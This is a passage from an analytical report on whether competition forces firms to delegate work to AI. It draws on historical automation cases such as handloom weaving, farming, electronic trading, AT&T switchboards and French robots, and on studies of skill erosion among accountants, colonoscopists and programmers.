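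The speed of displacement is also uncertain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030. With modest change, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, and a layoff trap would be hard to detect. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Yet GDP grows by 15 percent a year, so mass displacement need not reduce total spending. Much depends on what the owners of AI do with their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the gap narrows when owners spend more of their profits in the industry.

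Above all, the model is about lost demand rather than lost control. In it, automation only makes tasks cheaper, and owners keep full control of their firms. If every displaced worker found an equally well-paid job, the right tax would be zero even if AI made every decision in the industry. One could build an argument with the same structure as the layoff trap, in which each firm that delegates slightly weakens human influence for everyone but bears only a small part of that loss. But a tax based on that argument would need a price for lost influence, which payroll records don't contain.

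### When earlier choices make later ones harder

In the games above, firms choose based only on profits, and earlier choices don't affect later ones. In practice, each firm that adopts a technology can make it more attractive to the next. The economist Brian Arthur used this effect to explain lock-in. As Hila summarises the argument, adopters learn to use a technology better, it becomes more useful as more people have it, and large-scale production makes it cheaper. An inferior technology that many people already use can then be a better choice than a superior one that few people use.

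In another invented example, running a process with people is worth 12 to a firm and running it with AI is worth 10. The firm also gains 1 for every other firm that uses the same method, because suppliers, software makers and training providers adapt to whatever is common. Four firms happen to try AI early, perhaps because a vendor offers them a discount, and one sticks with people. The next firm compares 12 + 1 with 10 + 4 and picks AI, which makes AI even more attractive to the firm after it, and so on. Twenty firms that all used people would each be better off by 2 than twenty firms that all used AI, but no single firm can bring that about.

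This is an assurance game with more players. If all the firms returned the work to people at the same time, none would want to go back to delegating it to AI, so a shared standard or a fixed date for the change could be enough. That assumes the firms can still find people able to do the work.

Hila applies the idea to how people check AI output. They can argue with every answer and accept only what they can justify themselves. Less strictly, they may audit each answer, develop it jointly with the AI, or check only when the stakes are high. They can also accept whatever the AI produces unless an error is obvious, which amounts to delegation.

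In Hila's account, users move between these habits according to how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice, and how much effort checking takes. People who mainly want to understand something tend to trust the AI more as it does well and pull back when they find mistakes. Cautious people start by checking everything and gradually learn where they can stop. People who mainly want to get a lot done tend to settle into accepting the output. They may try to keep lightly checking important tasks, but often stop under pressure to save effort. Fluent, confident answers make it easier to accept the output unchecked, because they look competent whether or not they are right. People who check little also find few of the errors that would give them a reason to check more.

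Hila then argues that habits which suit each user can add up to a prisoner's dilemma for everyone. Suppose two consultancies use AI to write market reports. One spends two days checking each report, and the other sends it out the same afternoon. If clients can't tell the difference, the careful firm has higher costs and gains nothing from them. Yet checking benefits everyone who later relies on the reports, and everyone is worse off as unchecked claims accumulate. Hila calls the result sociotechnical lock-in, in which a society settles on lower standards for what counts as known, rather than a market settling on inferior products as in Arthur's version.

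This argument is theoretical, and Hila chose the typical paths because they are plausible, without estimating how many people follow each one. Hila does not regard these habits as permanent, and a series of conspicuous errors could lead users to start checking again. Institutions could restore checking more reliably by requiring firms to show how they verified their work. In the consultancy example, such a rule would penalize the firm that skips the checks.

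### What weakens the pressure

A firm with high margins can refuse for longer. Under the survival condition, a firm with a 20 percent margin and no premium would last into the fifth year against the rival that ruins the 8 percent firm in the third. High margins often come with little competition, which also reduces the gap in the layoff model. But a monopolist that can afford to refuse may still delegate because it wants the savings, and its shareholders may insist on it.

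Loyal customers help in the same way, provided they can tell what they are paying for. A buyer who can't distinguish a human decision from an automated one has little reason to pay 5 percent more for the human one. Hila draws on an older result in economics that if a firm can prove the quality of its product, buyers will assume the worst about firms that stay silent. A trustworthy certificate of human work could therefore protect a refuser's premium, though it would have little effect on customers who care only about price.

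Delegating to AI often gains a firm very little. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues study the fixed cost of preparing AI for a task, for instance by training a model on it. A large firm can spread that cost over millions of repetitions, while a small one may never earn it back. They project that computer vision automation will reach 23 percent of American firms by 2035, but that those firms will account for 60 percent of employment. Most firms could therefore refuse to delegate without losing much, at least as long as they do not compete directly with the large ones and no vendor sells them a ready-made system.

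Workers can also reduce the gain. In April 2026 Meta began recording employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train its AI systems, and many employees believed these systems would replace them. More than 1,600 signed a petition against the programme, and by June Meta had scaled it back. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) describes this case and models a firm whose AI has to learn from the worker it will replace. Because the worker can obstruct the training, the firm may adopt AI more slowly and less often than would be efficient, the opposite of what happens in the layoff trap. This is a weak restraint, because in the model a credible bonus for completing the training removes it.

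Common rules can protect even a firm with thin margins and indifferent customers. If every competitor must keep a person in charge of a decision, or pay a tax for not doing so, a firm can refuse to delegate that decision to AI without losing its place in the market. The rule has to cover everyone who can take the firm's customers, and someone has to be able to check compliance. For competitors abroad, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a border charge like those used in carbon policy.

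## Did competition force producers to automate in the past?

The models of competitive pressure show how refusal could become unsustainable, but not how often that happens. Past cases give some idea, as long as we ask the same questions of each: whether the people who kept to the old method lost out, whether their rivals' machines caused the loss, and whether anyone could go on refusing in some part of the market. None of the cases below involves modern AI, and most are about manual work. Stock trading is the only one in which machines took over a stream of decisions.

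### Handloom weavers and the power loom

The automation of spinning at first helped Britain's handloom weavers. In the 1780s spinning mills made yarn cheap, and weaving expanded to use it, still on handlooms in people's homes. According to the economic historian Robert Allen (2017), the trade grew to a quarter of a million people, about a tenth of the adult male workforce, and their pay rose sharply. The high pay gave inventors a reason to mechanise weaving too. Edmund Cartwright spent decades and his whole fortune on the problem, but the power loom wasn't good enough to compete with hand weavers until the 1820s.

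Power looms kept improving through the 1830s and 1840s, and the price of cloth kept falling. Hand weavers were paid by the yard and did not become more productive, so their incomes fell too. After 1830 they earned barely enough to live on. Building labourers earned about a quarter more than weavers in 1770 and three times as much by 1840.

Weavers who stayed at the handloom clearly lost out, but the power loom can't explain all of their loss. Acemoglu and Johnson compile the best available figures in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Pay is in old pence (240 to the pound).

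| | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | almost none |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 250,000 (1834) | 75 (1830) | at least 100,000 (1833) |

The power loom spread too late to fully explain the collapse in British weavers' wages, although the Stone Center (2026), a research centre at MIT, writes that wages collapsed because the machine spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820. A weaver's weekly pay fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830, and 141 pence of that fall had happened by 1820. Even if each power loom did the work of three handlooms at that point, the machines would have woven only about 15 percent of the cloth. Crowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay, because weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the number of hand weavers grew by 30 percent between 1806 and 1820. The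 power loom better explains the fall after 1820, when the number of machines rose about sevenfold in thirteen years.

It is also hard to say that most of these weavers refused to automate. Power looms stood in factories, which a cottage family could not afford to build, and in 1820 those factories employed only about 11,000 weavers. The historian David Landes thought that many weavers were too attached to their independence to take better-paid factory work. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this may be part of the explanation but point out that few other jobs were available.

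Even so, hand weaving survived for decades, mainly because the weavers accepted lower pay and longer hours. They seem to have worked about four days a week in the best years, but by the 1830s they were working perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for much less money. A firm closes when its profit margin is gone, but a family working at home can cut its own living standards first, which helps explain why there were still about 250,000 hand weavers in 1834. Eventually even these sacrifices could not sustain hand weaving. In America, the power loom had almost completely replaced the handloom by 1860, according to *The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914*.

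Hand spinning collapsed faster because hand spinners could not accept pay low enough to compete with the machines. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with the machines of 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795. Allen estimates that women who spun at home earned 12 pence a day in 1770 and 5 pence in 1795. Most of them lived in the countryside, where no other work was available to them.

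The same machines put little pressure on French producers at the time. Labour was cheaper relative to equipment in France, so a spinning machine saved hardly any money. The French state subsidised the spinning jenny, yet in 1790 the country had only about 900, less than 5 percent of the number in England.

### The farm treadmill

American farmers in the twentieth century faced machines and methods that did pay, at least for whoever took them up first. In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane called their situation a treadmill. Hansen (2019), in *The agricultural treadmill*, sets out the steps, which are easier to follow with some invented numbers:

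1. Wheat sells for $200 a ton and costs every farmer $180 to grow, so each farmer earns $20 a ton.
2. A new harvester cuts the cost to $150. The few farmers who buy it early earn $50 a ton, because they don't grow enough wheat to affect the price.
3. More farmers buy the harvester, total output grows, and the price drops to $170. Everyone with a harvester is back to earning $20.
4. Farmers who never bought one now lose $10 on every ton.
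5. A better machine appears and the process starts again.

Early buyers gain only temporarily, while shoppers keep benefiting from cheaper food. The treadmill is harsher still because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so a larger harvest lowers the price a lot. Farmers are also slow to leave, because much of what they own is worth little in any other business. This delays the drop in supply that would let the price recover.

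The broad trends fit this account. American wheat yields rose over the past century while the price of wheat, adjusted for inflation, fell. Milk yields per cow rose almost identically in the United States and Denmark, despite very different farm policies. But Hansen concedes that it is hard to prove a direct effect of productivity on prices, and in earlier work he identified at least 25 influences on the price of food. National trends also don't show what happened to a farmer who refused. Finding out would require comparing farms that adopted late with otherwise similar farms that adopted early.

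Hansen also reports objections to the treadmill theory. One is that it assumes demand for crops grows slowly, although biofuels and livestock use more and more of them. Another is that farm incomes have lagged behind other incomes even in periods when demand grew faster than supply, which the theory can't explain. In a 1996 article with Richard Levins, Cochrane himself argued that government subsidies softened the fall in prices but drove up the price of land, so farmers' costs rose instead.

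Some farmers who went out of business had problems besides late adoption. CASSE's *Unlimited Competition Is Not Sustainable*, published by a group that campaigns against endless economic growth, quotes Cochrane calling the 1980s "an economic nightmare" for most farmers' finances. Productivity rose by 3 percent a year in that decade and farm prices fell, consistent with the treadmill, but interest rates also soared, which would have hurt indebted farmers whatever machines they used. Discrimination mattered too. The share of American farmers who were Black fell from 14 percent in 1920 to 4 percent in 1969, and *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) connects this to unfair policies on land, education and financial assistance, which could leave farmers unable to buy machines they had not refused.

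Hansen doubts that organic farming offers a niche where farmers can escape competitive pressure, even though organic farmers refuse some of the technology that other farmers use. In Denmark, organic farms have grown in size along with conventional ones, and their cows' milk yields have risen in parallel. Between 2000 and 2019, organic milk and egg prices moved almost exactly as conventional prices did, and fell even before adjusting for inflation.

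However, his price comparison sets organic and conventional eggs both to 100 in January 2000, so it can only show that the prices moved together. Organic farmers could have been getting a higher price the whole time. Their crop yields are about 70 percent of conventional yields, so a premium, lower costs or a subsidy must make up the difference. Danish organic farmers seem to have been able to refuse particular inputs for decades, but they have not been able to stay small or stop raising their output.

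### The speed race in electronic trading

A farmer who adopts a new technology late loses money over several seasons, whereas a slow trader can lose in a few thousandths of a second. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news pushes up a share's price on one exchange, offers to sell at the old price can stay open for an instant on another. The sellers rush to cancel these offers. The first trader to reach them makes an almost riskless profit, and whoever comes second gets nothing.

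The news is public and everyone knows what it means, so speed alone decides which firm wins. If every firm doubles its speed, the same firm still wins, and each has paid for the faster equipment. Human traders cannot compete, because the race is over before a person could read the new price. Firms that want these profits have to let a program decide on each trade, though people still write the program, set its limits and switch it off.

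Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), blame the race for speed on the way exchanges work. They propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together at a single price, in an auction held, for example, every tenth of a second. Being a millionth of a second faster would then rarely help a trader, and firms would have to compete on price. Machines would still do the trading, but the pressure to keep making them faster would largely disappear.

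Trading firms that race each other on speed cannot compete without automating, but few firms are in that race. Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading* summarises measurements in which six firms account for over 80 percent of all wins and losses. An average race is worth only about half of the smallest step by which a price can move, but there are so many races that the total comes to about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Other investors pay for this through slightly worse prices. They lose about half a basis point, or $5 on a trade of $100,000, so a pension fund that refuses to race loses very little.

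A few people also still trade in person on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* reports that the number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred by early 2020. Electronic trading probably caused most of that decline. The exchange closed the floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19, which let researchers test whether the remaining brokers were still useful.

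In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) compared stocks that lost their floor traders with stocks that didn't. For the stocks that lost them, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors rose, by 2 to 6 percent according to the University at Buffalo (2023). Roesch explains that people on the floor pass on information that electronic systems can't, and that clients trust brokers to use some judgement.

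*Vestigial Tails*, a study of the auctions that set closing prices, found instead that the auctions worked better without the trading floor. The exchange gives traders who use floor brokers more freedom to submit and cancel orders late, which leaves everyone else with incomplete information. If the study is right, some floor brokers still have jobs more because of the exchange's rules than because people do anything better than machines.

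### AT&T's switchboards

The telephone company AT&T, by contrast, had hardly any competitors for most of the twentieth century. In March 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that could connect calls without an operator. He offered it to the Bell System, the network that AT&T went on to lead. According to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed, Bell never replied. Its managers believed that no machine could match the flexible, attentive service that operators gave.

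AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) examine why the transition took so long.

AT&T was slow to automate partly because it had built its whole business around operators. The operator who answered a call also timed it and wrote the billing ticket. AT&T's telephones, directories, buildings and prices were all designed for a system with operators. In big cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, so a dial with only numbers was no use until somebody thought of adding letters. AT&T had to solve dozens of problems like this before automation was worthwhile.

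AT&T also faced its main competition before it automated. After Bell's patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and a few of them used Strowger's automatic switch. AT&T studied their equipment and ran its own trials, but kept using operators. A settlement with the government in 1913 effectively made it a regulated monopoly, and its engineers began recommending automatic switching for large cities in 1917. Rivals with automatic switches did not drive AT&T to adopt them, but this is a fairly weak test of competitive pressure, because few of the independents had automated and AT&T could buy them up or refuse to connect their calls.

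The growth of its own network, rather than competition, pushed AT&T to automate telephone switching. A system with 2,000 telephones has about 2 million possible pairs of callers, and one with 45,000 has about a billion, so connecting calls by hand became much harder as cities grew. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, operators made up more than half of its staff, and it worried about running out of suitable young women to hire. Its engineers expected automatic switching to reduce the number of operators it needed by 70 to 80 percent. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the number of operators in smaller cities fell by nearly half after the switch to dialling. Many operators stayed on to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

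Manual telephone switching lasted much longer in small towns because it worked well enough there. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had some automatic switching, as did 31 percent of those ranked 101st to 500th, but only 7 percent of places ranked below 500th did. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it finally changed to automatic switching.

Feigenbaum and Gross are not sure that AT&T was slow to automate because it was a monopoly. Regulators tied its permitted profits to the capital it had invested, which gave it a reason to buy expensive machinery. Competition would also have split the market, leaving each company with fewer calls over which to spread the cost. They cite a study of cement plants, which were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns when they had more local competitors. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took just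 as long as AT&T. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's transition ran from 1912 to 1991.

### French firms and robots

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) provides better evidence than case histories of what a typical firm loses when its rivals automate. It uses data on 55,390 French manufacturing firms between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of them bought industrial robots in those years, but these firms were large and accounted for 20 percent of manufacturing employment. In a typical industry, 13 percent of firms in the top 1 percent by sales bought robots, while almost none in the bottom fifth did.

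The study first compares robot buyers with other firms in the same industry and local labour market, allowing for differences in size and productivity. It then measures each firm's exposure to rivals with robots. For example, if two firms mainly make plastics but one also sells car parts, the one selling car parts faces more automated competition when many car-parts makers buy robots. Ten points more adoption by competitors means, roughly, that robot buyers' share of sales in a firm's markets is ten percentage points higher.

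The table first gives results that count every firm equally, then results that give more weight to firms with more employees. Value added is what a firm earns from its sales after paying for materials and other inputs, and the labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers. An asterisk marks an estimate whose standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, is more than half the size of the estimate.

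| Change from 2010 to 2015 | Every firm equal | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms that bought robots, compared with others** | | |
| Value added | +20.4% | +9.4% |
| Hours of employment | +10.9% | +5.4% |
| Value added per hour | +9.5% | +4.0%* |
| Productivity of all inputs together | +2.4% | −1.1%* |
| Hourly wage | +0.9% | −0.8%* |
| Labour share | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| Production workers' share of jobs | −1.6 points | −0.6 points* |
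| **For each 10 points more adoption by competitors** | | |
| Hours of employment | −1.1% | −2.5% |
| Value added | −1.0%* | −2.1%* |

Robot buyers grew, and firms that competed with them shrank. Acemoglu told MIT News, in *Robots help some firms, even while workers across industries struggle*, that early adopters expanded at the expense of competitors whose costs were not falling. Two other findings support his explanation. Among exporters, for which the study has price data, those that bought robots tended to lower their prices. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2019) also found losses at Spanish firms whose competitors adopted robots. Across a whole industry, the average level of adoption was associated with 3.2 percent lower employment. Robot buyers' own hiring added 0.7 percent, while losses linked to competitors' adoption subtracted 3.9 percent.

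But a firm can employ fewer people and still make a healthy profit. Value added is closer to what matters to a firm that refuses to automate, but the evidence that it falls is weaker. The weighted estimate is a fall of 2.1 percent with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 1 percent.

Firms that bought robots might have taken customers from their rivals even without the robots, because a company that expects to grow has more reason to invest. Comparing firms with different exposure to automated rivals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some markets may have been changing for other reasons.

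The study also leaves out every firm that closed before 2015, including any that competition drove out of business in those five years, so the harm to firms that refused to adopt robots could be larger than the estimates suggest. It leaves out new firms too, some of which may have managed well without robots.

On the other hand, 99 percent of the firms in the study bought no robots in those five years and were still in business at the end. Many were too small to profit from a robot, and some may have bought theirs before 2010, so not all of them were refusing to automate. Even so, most French manufacturers could go five years without buying a robot, and those whose competitors automated more typically lost a few percent of their employment.

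### How fast and how completely refusal became unaffordable

| Case | How fast | How completely | Where refusal survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaving | About 30 years from good pay to bare subsistence | Almost completely in the end | Among weavers who accepted poverty |
| American farming | Repeated rounds over decades | Uncertain, because national trends don't follow individual refusers | In organic farming, for some inputs only |
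| Trading on speed | Within a fraction of a second in each race | Completely inside the race, hardly at all outside it | Among long-term investors and a few hundred floor brokers |
| AT&T's switchboards | 30 years before it started and almost 60 more to finish | In big cities as the network grew, though not because of rivals | In small towns until 1978 |
| French robots | A few percent of employment over five years | Far from completely among firms that stayed open | In most firms, especially small ones |

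Competition forced producers to automate fastest where the machine had an enormous advantage and customers, such as buyers of yarn or shares, did not care whether a person or a machine did the work. Where the machine saved little, as in French spinning or on a small island's telephone exchange, producers could do without it for decades.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often competition forces automation, because writers mostly chose them for how they ended. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, note that handloom weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators are the standard illustrations in discussions of jobs and AI. Trades wiped out by machines left petitions, parliamentary inquiries and angry pamphlets, while machines that failed left very little. In the 1740s and 1750s, for example, the inventors Wyatt and Paul tried to spin with rollers at a mill in Birmingham,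 which went bust. Hardly anybody writes about the hand spinners who ignored it and lost nothing.

Selection can also favor slow adopters, since AT&T interests economists because it was so slow to automate. The French study is less affected because it started with firms across a whole sector, regardless of how their sales changed. It is probably the best evidence here on what an ordinary firm faces, but it covers only one kind of machine, over five years, in firms that survived.

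## Does automation destroy the skills needed to do without it?

Handloom weavers in the 1830s could barely live on their trade, but they still knew how to weave. If the price of hand-woven cloth had recovered, they could have made a living from it again right away. Going back is harder when people have relied on a machine for so long that nobody can do the work without it.

Individuals, occupations and organisations can all lose skills. A person who stops practising a task gets worse at it. If an occupation stops training newcomers, its skill disappears when the present members retire, even if none of them forgets anything. An organisation can lose the knowledge of how the work was done, for instance when the one employee who knew which figures to check takes another job. It matters which of these losses a study measures, because the remedies differ. A surgeon who is out of practice could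 probably recover under supervision within months, while a country with no surgeons left would need foreign teachers and many years.

### Deskilling and bargaining power

The best-known theory of deskilling comes from *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), in which the American Marxist Harry Braverman argued that managers deliberately take the skill out of work. A craftsman who understands a whole job can largely decide how and how fast to do it, and he is hard to replace. If managers split the job into simple steps and keep the planning to themselves, they can hire cheaper workers for each step and control what those workers do. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this strategy from skill erosion, a gradual loss that nobody intends.

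If Braverman was right, workers who lose their skills also lose the power to resist a machine they dislike. Workers whom nobody can replace can stop production by striking, but the employer can ignore them once anyone can learn their work in a week. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect whole societies to lose influence when institutions no longer need people's work.

Unusually good data exist for testing the claim about skill. In the 1890s the US Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor to compare hand and machine production. His agents visited factories with the most modern machinery and recorded every step in making a precisely defined product, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes. They also looked for workshops that still made the same product by hand, or for people who remembered doing so. One account went back to 1813. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) matched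 4,398 operations that appear in both methods and used job titles to classify the workers by skill.

Skilled manual workers did 43 percent of the work in the average hand operation and 12 percent in the factory version. In 36 percent of the operations, less skilled workers took over at least part of the work, and usually all of it.

Mechanisation accounts for only a small part of this deskilling. Almost half of the factory operations used no engine power, yet the skilled share of working time fell by 24 percentage points in those operations, compared with 36 points in the powered ones. A simple comparison is unreliable, however, because factory owners chose where to install machines. Atack and colleagues therefore asked an expert in the history of technology which activities could have been mechanised by 1900. The expert judged that cutting and sewing could have been, but not overseeing.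 Using only this difference in feasibility, they estimate that mechanisation accounts for 16 percent of the deskilling.

The division of labour seems to have mattered more. The average worker performed 49 percent of the steps in a hand workshop and 9 percent in a factory. This change accounts for about 45 percent of the deskilling, although Atack and colleagues do not claim the relationship is causal.

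This partly supports Braverman, who accused managers of splitting up jobs. But Atack and colleagues think jobs were split up mainly because better transport opened larger markets, and their data contain nothing about managers' motives. There is also little sign in the figures that the remaining skilled workers lost bargaining power. When operations are weighted by their length, skilled workers' share of working time fell from 36 to 16 percent, and their share of labour costs fell from 38 to 17 percent. They seem to have kept their pay advantage over less skilled workers, though there was much less work for them.

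The study shows that trades needed fewer skilled people, but it can't show that individuals lost their skills, because the factory operative was usually a different person from the artisan who had once done the same task. It probably overstates the change in manufacturing as a whole, because the agents looked for the most advanced factories.

It also leaves out jobs that the factory created, because it covers only steps that both methods had in common and includes almost no office staff. In American manufacturing as a whole, the share of skilled manual workers fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910, but the share of operatives and labourers rose by only 7. White-collar workers must have made up most of the difference. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in 1998 that machines and skill had become complements by the early twentieth century. Industries that used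 more machinery and electricity employed better-educated manual workers, partly because electric motors replaced labourers who carried things and created work for people who could maintain equipment.

Machines can raise the demand for skill, and this can restore workers' bargaining power, because an electrician who goes on strike can stop a factory. But it doesn't restore the ability to do without the machines. The electrician can't make shoes by hand, and a country can become more skilled overall while losing the skills it would need to return to making things by hand.

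### An accounting firm drops its software

Organisations rarely find out how much skill they have lost to automation, because they rarely give up an automated system that works. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a company that did, an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. Their study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm.

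The lost skill was managing fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. A company that buys a lorry spreads the cost over several years, and in AccComp's country the amount it writes off in its accounts can differ from the amount it writes off for tax. Someone has to track these differences for every asset, or they build up into a mismatch that is very hard to trace. The official rules offer little practical guidance, so accountants mostly learn on the job.

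In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did nearly all of this. Accountants typed in what an asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the program produced a finished tax report. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, which one accountant copied and pasted. The program hardly ever made a mistake. The accountants rarely opened the function that explained its calculations, and they no longer checked the reports, although they were still legally responsible for them.

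AccComp's one precaution was to make an accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching them to her colleagues. They found it hard to pay attention because they knew the program would handle any change in the law.

In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system because they wanted the whole company to use the same software. Before the change, they asked the accountants which features the new system would need. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the accountants could not give a full answer because they did not know everything the old program did. The managers left out a function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, because they considered it a luxury. Months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't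 add up. By then the one accountant with up-to-date knowledge had left the company, unhappy about the decision.

All three kinds of loss occurred at AccComp. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, had once done the work by hand but was no longer sure how. Amy joined around the time the program was introduced and never properly learned the work. The company as a whole no longer knew that the allocation was a task somebody had to do.

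Unlike in Braverman's story, nobody at AccComp took skill away from the accountants to control them. The accountants loved the program and begged for its functions back, while the managers insisted that people should know how to do the work. The knowledge had moved to the software company, which AccComp then had to pay for help. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that this kind of dependence gives a supplier more bargaining power over its customer.

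They explain the erosion as a loop. Relying on the program made the work easier, and its reliability made people complacent, so they stopped following what it did. As their skill faded, the manual task became harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the program. The firm went through the same loop, since good results made training look unnecessary.

The evidence for this comes from people's memories, because nobody tested the accountants before or after. Only three interviewees had used both the old program and its replacement. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied the firm closely because the loss of skill had already come to light, so the case shows that an organisation can lose an important skill within seven years, but not how often this happens.

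### Colonoscopists after exposure to AI

Medicine has better measurements. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel to look for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera passes. The doctor still looks at the screen and makes the decisions, so this is assistance rather than delegation.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggested that even assistance from AI could weaken doctors' skill. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study measured how often 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, when working without AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found one in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, when they used AI for some patients, they found one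 in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Nobody assigned patients at random, and the two periods fell in different seasons. If the doctors tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the remaining patients even if their skill had not declined. The study still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but it could adjust only for differences it had recorded.

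A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

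| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from where it had started. Six doctors found polyps less often than before, five found them more often, and two stayed about the same.

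Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors at a hospital that gave up AI would perform worse for a few months and then recover.

But the Norwegian study may have missed a loss of skill. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors even while it was running, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, and a tool that people ignore is unlikely to erode their skill. The less experienced doctors were, on average, nearly a year and a half further into the study by the last phase, and any improvement they would have made anyway could have hidden a loss. Three of them did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in that phase.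 The results are also statistically compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Other research also gives reason to doubt a general decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection rates held steady after AI arrived, although there too the effect of AI is hard to separate from ordinary learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better than those trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors, using past records. On balance, AI assistance may make experienced doctors less attentive while they use it, but there is little evidence so far that it permanently damages their skills.

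### Programmers learning a new library

The colonoscopy studies mostly followed people who already had the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) examined whether people acquire a skill if AI helps them from the start. They asked software developers to complete a task with an unfamiliar Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something such as a download. They randomly assigned the developers to work with or without an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz.

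The developers with AI averaged 50 percent and those without it 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company both researchers are associated with. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. This is a problem because people who let AI write code need to be able to tell when the code is wrong.

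How much participants learned varied with how they used the AI. Shen and Tamkin, as quoted in sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, describe six ways of working with it. Participants who delegated the coding entirely saved some time but didn't learn the library. Three of the other approaches kept participants thinking about the problem, and those participants learned well. Since participants chose their own approach, the more motivated ones may have picked the approaches that taught them most.

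In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the experiment proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as many readers assumed. Engineer's Codex notes that it had only 52 participants, 26 in each group, and warns against taking the result too far. The participants also had no skill with the library to begin with, so the experiment did not test whether people lose skills they already have. It does show that people can finish a piece of work without learning from it. That is no loss to a programmer unless they need the library again, and they might learn it then.

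Later work on programming has mixed results. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks, improve productivity but harm understanding. But *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites an earlier study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17, in which access to a code generator did not damage learning.

Evidence from working programmers is mixed too. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64 percent of survey respondents named skill degradation as a challenge. However, 19 of the 20 people interviewed said they built their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work. One interviewee who had used AI to build a project with tools he didn't know could check that it worked but not whether the code was sound.

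Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they used AI, they read less documentation, spent less time stepping through code to see how it runs, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported solving hard problems independently about as often as before. These self-reports deserve some caution, because the accountants at AccComp also noticed no problem until they no longer had the program.

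### A model of skill and delegation
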